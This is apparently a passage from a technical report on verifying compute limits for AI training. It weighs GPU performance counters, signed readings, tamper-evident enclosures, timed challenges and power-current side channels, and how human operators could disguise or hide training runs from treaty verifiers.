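A verifier should make sure that the exporter and the database keep blanks distinct from zeros. A zero means that the tensor cores did nothing, while a blank means that their activity is unknown. If a program along the way turns blanks into zeros, an hour of training could look like an idle hour.

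Some gaps have innocent causes. Engineers pause DCGM to debug slow jobs, and NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* describe a known issue that made some metrics unavailable for some intervals while a program was using the GPU. A verifier who treated every gap as a violation would accuse many honest operators.

Ignoring the gaps would be worse. On 10,000 H100s, 1% of a month is 73,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 10²³ operations at 40% of the BF16 peak. Even 0.1% is enough for 10²², the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. The safest rule is to count every gap as unverified time and set a limit on the total. The operator could then reduce the total by announcing pauses in advance and letting the verifier rerun some of the work.

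Power draw and temperature can help explain a gap. The pause applies to the profiling fields, so DCGM should continue to report both. If power stayed low, the GPUs were probably idle. High power shows that they were busy, but not whether they were running training or prefill.

An operator who can forge readings has little reason to withhold them, since a false value attracts less attention than a missing one. If the readings were signed, withholding them would be the easiest way left to hide a training run, and the limit on gaps in the readings would largely determine how much an operator could hide.

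## Authenticating counters and checking them from outside

A verifier who can't trust the operator's software can either protect the counter readings from that software or measure the GPU in some other way. Engineers have designed ways to protect the readings but have built very little of what they designed. Measurements that avoid the counters are more developed, although researchers have only tried them on one GPU at a time.

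### Three protections for a reading

Rahman and Tajdari set out three requirements, each blocking a different attack, that a monitoring system would have to meet before a verifier could rely on its readings.

| Requirement | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|
| The monitoring program gets counter values from a source the operator can't alter, such as an isolated part of the GPU's firmware. | The operator's driver returns a tensor activity of 0.09 when the counter recorded 0.40. |
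| The GPU signs each reading with a key held in hardware, together with a fresh random number from the verifier. | Someone replaces the reading with one from a permitted workload, or sends an old reading again. |
| The monitoring program proves which code it is running, including the classifier. | The operator installs a classifier that labels everything as inference. |

The first two requirements only work together. If a driver could choose what the GPU signs, it could get a fresh signature on an old reading, so the same protected firmware has to read the counter and sign the result.

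A verifier needs the third protection only if the classifier runs in the data centre. The classifier uses only the readings, so a verifier could run it on its own machines, but the operator may not want second-by-second readings to leave the building. In that case, the verifier needs proof that nobody has replaced the classifier.

None of these protections stops an operator from disguising the work itself. If an operator disguises training well, the signed counter readings will accurately record a workload that looks like something else.

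### Signed running totals

O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could take and sign measurements with the help of a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the machine's other software can't read or alter. They call this compute accounting, and it has five steps:

1. The chip creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to the verifier before any measurements begin.
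2. Meters on the chip count clock cycles or some other sign of computation.
3. A program in the TEE collects the counts.
4. The chip signs the counts with its private key.
5. The verifier uses the public key to check that the counts came from that chip and that nobody changed them on the way.

An operator can hide less by withholding readings if the chip signs a running total instead of a separate average for every second, because the next total includes the work done in the gap. A GPU in the 8-billion-parameter training run adds about 732 million busy tensor-core cycles to its total every second, so after an hour of withheld readings the next total would be about 2.6 trillion cycles higher than the last one reported.

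A running total has to survive a restart, or the operator could erase it by switching the GPU off and on. O'Gara and colleagues include monotonic counters, which can only go up, among the components that such mechanisms could use. Today's software doesn't offer signed totals.

A signature also provides no information about chips that send no readings. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could report selectively, so they want trustworthy records of which chips belong to a cluster.

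TEEs have a mixed security record. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs and a recent low-cost attack that affected NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode. That mode is the closest existing product to what O'Gara and colleagues describe, but it currently turns the performance counters off. To support their design, NVIDIA would have to let the protected software read the counters while hiding them from everyone else.

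### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

A separate chip could take the measurements instead. In *Part II* of a three-part report on hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a *guarantee processor* that collects data about a GPU's work, checks the data against agreed rules and signs a certificate with the result. The detailed data do not have to leave the machine.

The processor would be small enough that its designers could publish the whole design. Each side in an agreement could then check randomly selected chips against it. This would help a verifier who doesn't want to trust NVIDIA, but the processor still needs true data from a chip that NVIDIA made. If it plugs into an ordinary expansion slot, it has to read the GPU's memory and counters through several other components. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator may be able to falsify those reads.

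They therefore prefer a design they call an interlock, in which data can enter or leave only through a component that the guarantee processor controls. The most practical candidate is the network adapter, because other companies can already make replacements for it. An interlock there would record how much data GPUs exchange between machines, which DCGM's fields for network adapters don't report. For example, if 128 GPUs were part of the larger training run described earlier, it would record at least 8 GB/s of gradients.

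A network interlock can't monitor traffic that stays inside a machine, so the verifier would still need counters to judge what eight GPUs in the same machine do among themselves.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a way to check a record that closely resembles a kernel trace. As the GPU works, its software declares each operation and the blocks of memory it uses. The guarantee processor picks a random sample of these operations, repeats part of each calculation and compares the results. They suggest giving it about as much computing power as one of the GPU's SMs, which is enough to repeat roughly 0.5% of the work.

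That sample would quickly expose a trace with many false entries. If a GPU runs 5,000 kernels of similar size per second, the processor could check 25 of them each second. If a tenth of the declared kernels never ran, the chance of missing all the false ones after one second would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. After two seconds, it would be about 0.5%.

The sample can't include a kernel that the operator left off the list, so the verifier would still need the counters to test whether the listed kernels account for all the work.

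The volume of data could be a problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each GPU runs about 10 kernels per second and that each kernel takes 1 kB to describe, which adds up to 1 GB/s for 100,000 GPUs. At 5,000 kernels per second, the total would be 500 GB/s. The processors would have to analyse most of this locally and pass on only summaries.

### Keeping the enclosure closed

An operator with physical access could bypass the guarantee processor or feed it false signals, so Petrie and Aarne put it in a sealed enclosure with the GPU. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A *tamper-responsive* one detects the intrusion itself, for example through a broken conductor in its walls, and erases its keys or disables the GPU. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past work.

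Cooling makes it difficult to seal GPUs in an enclosure. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. GPUs also fail, and repairing them means breaking the seal. A larger enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit tightly around each chip, but anyone who opens it gets access to many GPUs at once.

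Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Doing so secretly on thousands of machines would be much harder. Inspectors could open a random sample of enclosures, just as they could re-run a random sample of requests. If an operator had tampered with a tenth of all its enclosures, opening 44 at random would almost certainly expose the tampering, provided that the inspectors could recognize the signs.

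### How much of this exists

Most of these designs had not been built by April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne published their report. They mention a prototype that measures power at high resolution, but describe no working device that reads a GPU's performance counters and signs the results.

Some of the parts exist separately. IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest US government rating for tamper resistance, but these protect small cryptographic processors that produce far less heat than a GPU. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing TEE-based signed records of AI training, which record the software and data the machine loaded but not how busy the GPU was.

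Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that equipment added to existing machines could be ready in two to four years if it was easy to integrate, and that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would replace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. For the next few years, a verifier may therefore have to rely on evidence that doesn't come from the counters.

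### Timed challenges

Monfared and colleagues assume that the operator may have altered both the host and the GPU's firmware. The verifier gives the GPU a problem and times the answer, rather than relying on reports of how busy the GPU is. If the answer comes late, other work was probably using the part of the GPU that the problem needs.

They tested four kinds of challenge:

| Challenge | What the GPU has to do | What slows the answer |
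|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try random inputs until one produces a sufficiently small output | Competition for memory and general-purpose units |
| Delay function | Repeat a calculation in which each step needs the previous result | Competition for general-purpose units |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large matrices chosen by the verifier | Competition for tensor cores |
| Memory residency | Answer from a large block of random data stored in the GPU's memory | Moving the block out of that memory |

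Proof of work depends on luck, so a single answer says little. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the GPU makes *r* attempts per second, then

average solving time = 1 ÷ (*p* × *r*)

Another job that takes half the GPU's capacity would halve *r* and double the average time. But individual times vary by as much as the average, and the error in an average of *n* times shrinks only as 1 ÷ √*n*. The verifier would need about 400 answers to bring the error down to 5%, just enough to notice a 10% slowdown.

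The delay function is much steadier. It mainly squares a very large number and keeps the remainder after dividing by another, many thousands of times. Extra processors can't shorten the sequence, so the time rises almost in proportion to the number of steps. Monfared and colleagues ran 128 or 256 such sequences at once on a T4 and found that language models running alongside them delayed the answers.

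The matrix challenge is the most relevant to a limit on training because it occupies the tensor cores. The researchers used matrices 32,768 numbers wide on an H100. Multiplying two of them takes 70 trillion operations, which require at least 71 milliseconds at the chip's peak 16-bit speed. As in proof of work, the GPU repeats the calculation until a result meets a random condition. The answers arrived later when a larger language model shared the GPU.

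The verifier can check the answer without a similar GPU. If the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the verifier can pick a random list of zeros and ones, *v*, and compare A × (B × *v*) with C × *v*. A wrong result passes this test at most half the time, so the chance that it passes five rounds, each with a new *v*, is at most 1 in 32. For matrices of this size, all five rounds together take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

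For the memory challenge, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB with a block of random data. At unpredictable times, at most two minutes apart, it sends a new random number, which the GPU has to combine with data from all over the block. When the researchers moved the block to the host's memory, responses took over 350 milliseconds longer, a difference that was easy to see in 550 tests.

### What a slow answer shows

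A slow answer shows that something else was using the GPU, but not what it was. All the competing jobs in these tests were language models doing inference, so the study provides no evidence that the challenges can distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues present their results as indicators of use rather than proof. They set no thresholds and report no error rates.

Challenges therefore work better for checking that a GPU is idle than for checking a trace of inference. A GPU that the operator has declared idle should answer every challenge at full speed. On a GPU that serves customers, the verifier would also have to know how much the declared work should slow each answer.

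The operator could also have a spare GPU answer the computing challenges. Monfared and colleagues suggest using tiny rounding differences to detect whether a different GPU model did the work, but another H100 would round the same way. The memory challenge is harder to redirect because one H100 can hold only one 60 GB block. If every GPU has to answer for its own block at the same time, spare GPUs don't help much.

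Filling the memory also limits what else can run. With 20 GB left, an H100 couldn't serve the 8-billion-parameter model to 32 users with 2,000-token conversations, because that takes about 24 GB. Training is more flexible because the model and optimizer data can be split across more GPUs. Each GPU's share would be 16 GB with eight GPUs and 2 GB with 64, plus room for intermediate results. The challenge would therefore make hidden training slower and more awkward, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

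The first three challenges use power and slow down honest work while they run. The memory challenge hardly affected the language models' speed in a ten-minute test, but few operators would give up three-quarters of the memory on GPUs they need.

### Measuring the supply current

The current in a GPU's power cable also provides evidence of its workload. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the wires that supply an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The coil detects fluctuations in the current by sensing the changing magnetic field around the wires. It took 10 million readings per second.

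Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. They reduced each recording to 30 features, most of which describe how much of the signal falls in each frequency range. None of the features depends on the overall size of the current. A random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

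This result is especially relevant to the prefill problem because the inference recordings contained only forward passes, with the same batch size as training and no decode. Under these conditions, tensor and DRAM activity can be almost identical for training and prefill. The current still differed, mainly because the optimizer update draws less current than the work around it. A fast probe can record this update, which DCGM's averages nearly erase.

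Very fast sampling was unnecessary. Almost all of the signal lay below 20 kHz, and when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell by two percentage points, to about 95%. A verifier could therefore use cheaper equipment than theirs.

### Disguises and the optimizer update

The two researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. They split the optimizer update into pieces, slowed the work, mixed training steps with inference, or mixed inference with LoRA fine-tuning. In their examples, these disguises reduced training throughput by 28–69%.

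The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of disguised recordings that the classifier recognized as training. In the last column, the classifier's training data included the other three disguises but not the one in that row.

| Disguise | No disguises in the training data | Other disguises in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Update split into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slower training | 74–92% | 100% |
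| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| LoRA mixed with inference, plus a search for updates | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The last row uses an extra rule. In the LoRA disguise, the update took up only about 1% of each recording, too little to change features calculated over all five seconds. The rule instead looks for a single short dip:

dip depth = 1 − (weakest 20-millisecond average ÷ median strength)

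If the signal drops to a third of its usual strength for 20 milliseconds, the depth is 0.67. The rule changes the label to training if the dip is deep enough and most of the signal during it lies below 10 kHz. Gargiulo and Kulp chose a depth threshold that caused no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, so a verifier should expect some on new workloads.

Relying on the optimizer update may be a weakness in a large training run. If 10,000 GPUs share the update of a trillion weights, each updates 100 million and moves about 3 GB of data. That takes about a millisecond on an H100, so a 20-millisecond average would mostly hide it. The GPUs would also have to wait for one another's data, which might affect the current differently, but the study covers only one GPU.

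### Comparing current with declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests Scher and Thiergart's baseline idea. The verifier records the current while the GPU does permitted work, then looks for anything that differs from those recordings, so it doesn't need examples of every way to hide training.

Kimpson used the same type of GPU and probe as Gargiulo and Kulp and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idle time. The method has four steps:

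1. Divide the recordings into five-second windows and calculate 25 features for each.
2. Fit an *isolation forest* to windows of declared work. This is a set of random trees that repeatedly split the data. An unusual window ends up alone after fewer splits and gets a higher score.
3. Use separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5% of their windows exceed.
4. During monitoring, start a new window every second and raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

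On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. The median delay for a new alarm was 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, so the monitor didn't pick out every episode separately.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It ran decode for only about half an hour and never ran prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but such a short test is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6.3 per hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large data centre, because 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 per hour.

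An alarm means only that the GPU's current didn't look like declared work. In Kimpson's test, undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms are appropriate if an agreement requires operators to declare all work, but inspectors would still have to find out what caused each one.

Kimpson also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings. The one trained on disguised examples labelled all the declared prefill as training. The other made that mistake for only 2.4% of prefill windows but completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. The recording equipment differed in some respects, so this isn't a repeat of the original test, but it suggests the 97% accuracy may not carry over to a new data centre.

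### A bad reference recording

A verifier who compares new measurements with a reference must make sure the reference is complete. When Kimpson included only decode in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. The verifier would soon notice such a mistake.

Other mistakes don't show up in results on declared work. When Kimpson fitted the forest to decode alone but set the threshold using both decode and idle recordings, the unfamiliar idle windows pushed the threshold up. The monitor then raised no false alarms on declared work, but it missed all 188 episodes.

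An operator could cause this kind of failure deliberately by training while the verifier records the reference. Adding 18 training windows (90 seconds of training) to the 340 that set the threshold hid one of the runs in which training shared the GPU with inference. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The verifier therefore needs to control what runs during the reference recordings and to test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. The recordings also need to cover more than one session, because a monitor using a reference from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode windows on other days.

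Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the model in the earlier examples. Kimpson also didn't adapt the disguises to the monitor or include LoRA mixed with inference, the hardest case in Gargiulo and Kulp's study. An operator who serves many models to a changing number of users would also declare far more varied work. The reference would have to cover all of it, which could leave more room to hide training.

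### Checking counters against outside power

A verifier can also test the counters against an outside measurement. Petrie and Aarne recommend power because it is hard to falsify without physically altering the equipment. The verifier would first run known loads under supervision, record both the counters and the power, and work out how they relate. Later, it would look for counter readings that don't fit the measured power.

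The easiest forgery to expose is a false claim that a GPU was idle, since a busy GPU draws much more power. Power measurements would also often expose replayed readings. If the readings came from an inference run that slowed down at 14:05 but the actual training didn't, the reported activity would drop while the current stayed high. To avoid detection over several hours, the operator would have to match every such change.

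Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test was a simple comparison of this kind, but nobody tried to forge the readings they checked.

The coils in the two current studies can't measure total power because they don't detect steady current, only fluctuations above 34 Hz, and they miss the power that the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board. To compare energy use with counter readings, the verifier would need a meter that measures voltage and steady current. The verifier could use this meter alongside the coil, which is better at detecting short phases.

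A skilled forger could still invent counter readings that match the measured power. The GPU's total power depends on its tensor cores, memory and other parts, so an operator might report less tensor activity and more memory traffic in amounts that imply the same total. Checking the counters against measured power reduces the number of false records that would pass, but it can't determine each counter's value.

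It is even less able to confirm individual kernels. At 20 kHz, one cycle of the signal lasts 50 microseconds, so most of the useful information is about changes that last at least that long. A GPU that runs 5,000 kernels per second spends an average of 200 microseconds on each, and many are shorter. Different kernels can also draw similar current, and several can run at once. Kimpson's method reduces five seconds of the signal, which covers about 25,000 kernels at that rate, to 25 numbers.

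Kimpson cites related research which found that a verifier can set a much tighter limit on hidden computation by re-running declared work than by using a power meter alone. The verifier measures how much energy a sample of the declared work needs, scales it up to the whole declaration and subtracts the result from the measured total. Any remaining energy could have gone to hidden work.

The limit depends on how accurately the verifier can predict the energy. Suppose 10,000 H100s run at 40% of their BF16 peak for a month, and the prediction is uncertain by 2%. If hidden training needs about as much energy per operation as the declared work, that uncertainty could hide 2 × 10²³ operations. This is below the level the draft treaty would prohibit but 20 times the level at which it would require approval.

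None of these studies tested a kernel trace, hardware counters and externally measured current together. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson recorded the current but didn't compare it with a trace or DCGM's counters, and Rahman and Tajdari compared power readings but had no trace. A combined test looks feasible, because both studies that measured current used a GPU hosted by Amodo Design, a company that provides instrumented hardware for security research. Researchers could save a trace and DCGM's readings during the same kinds of runs, have one team falsify some of the records, and ask another team to find the falsified ones with and without the current measurements.
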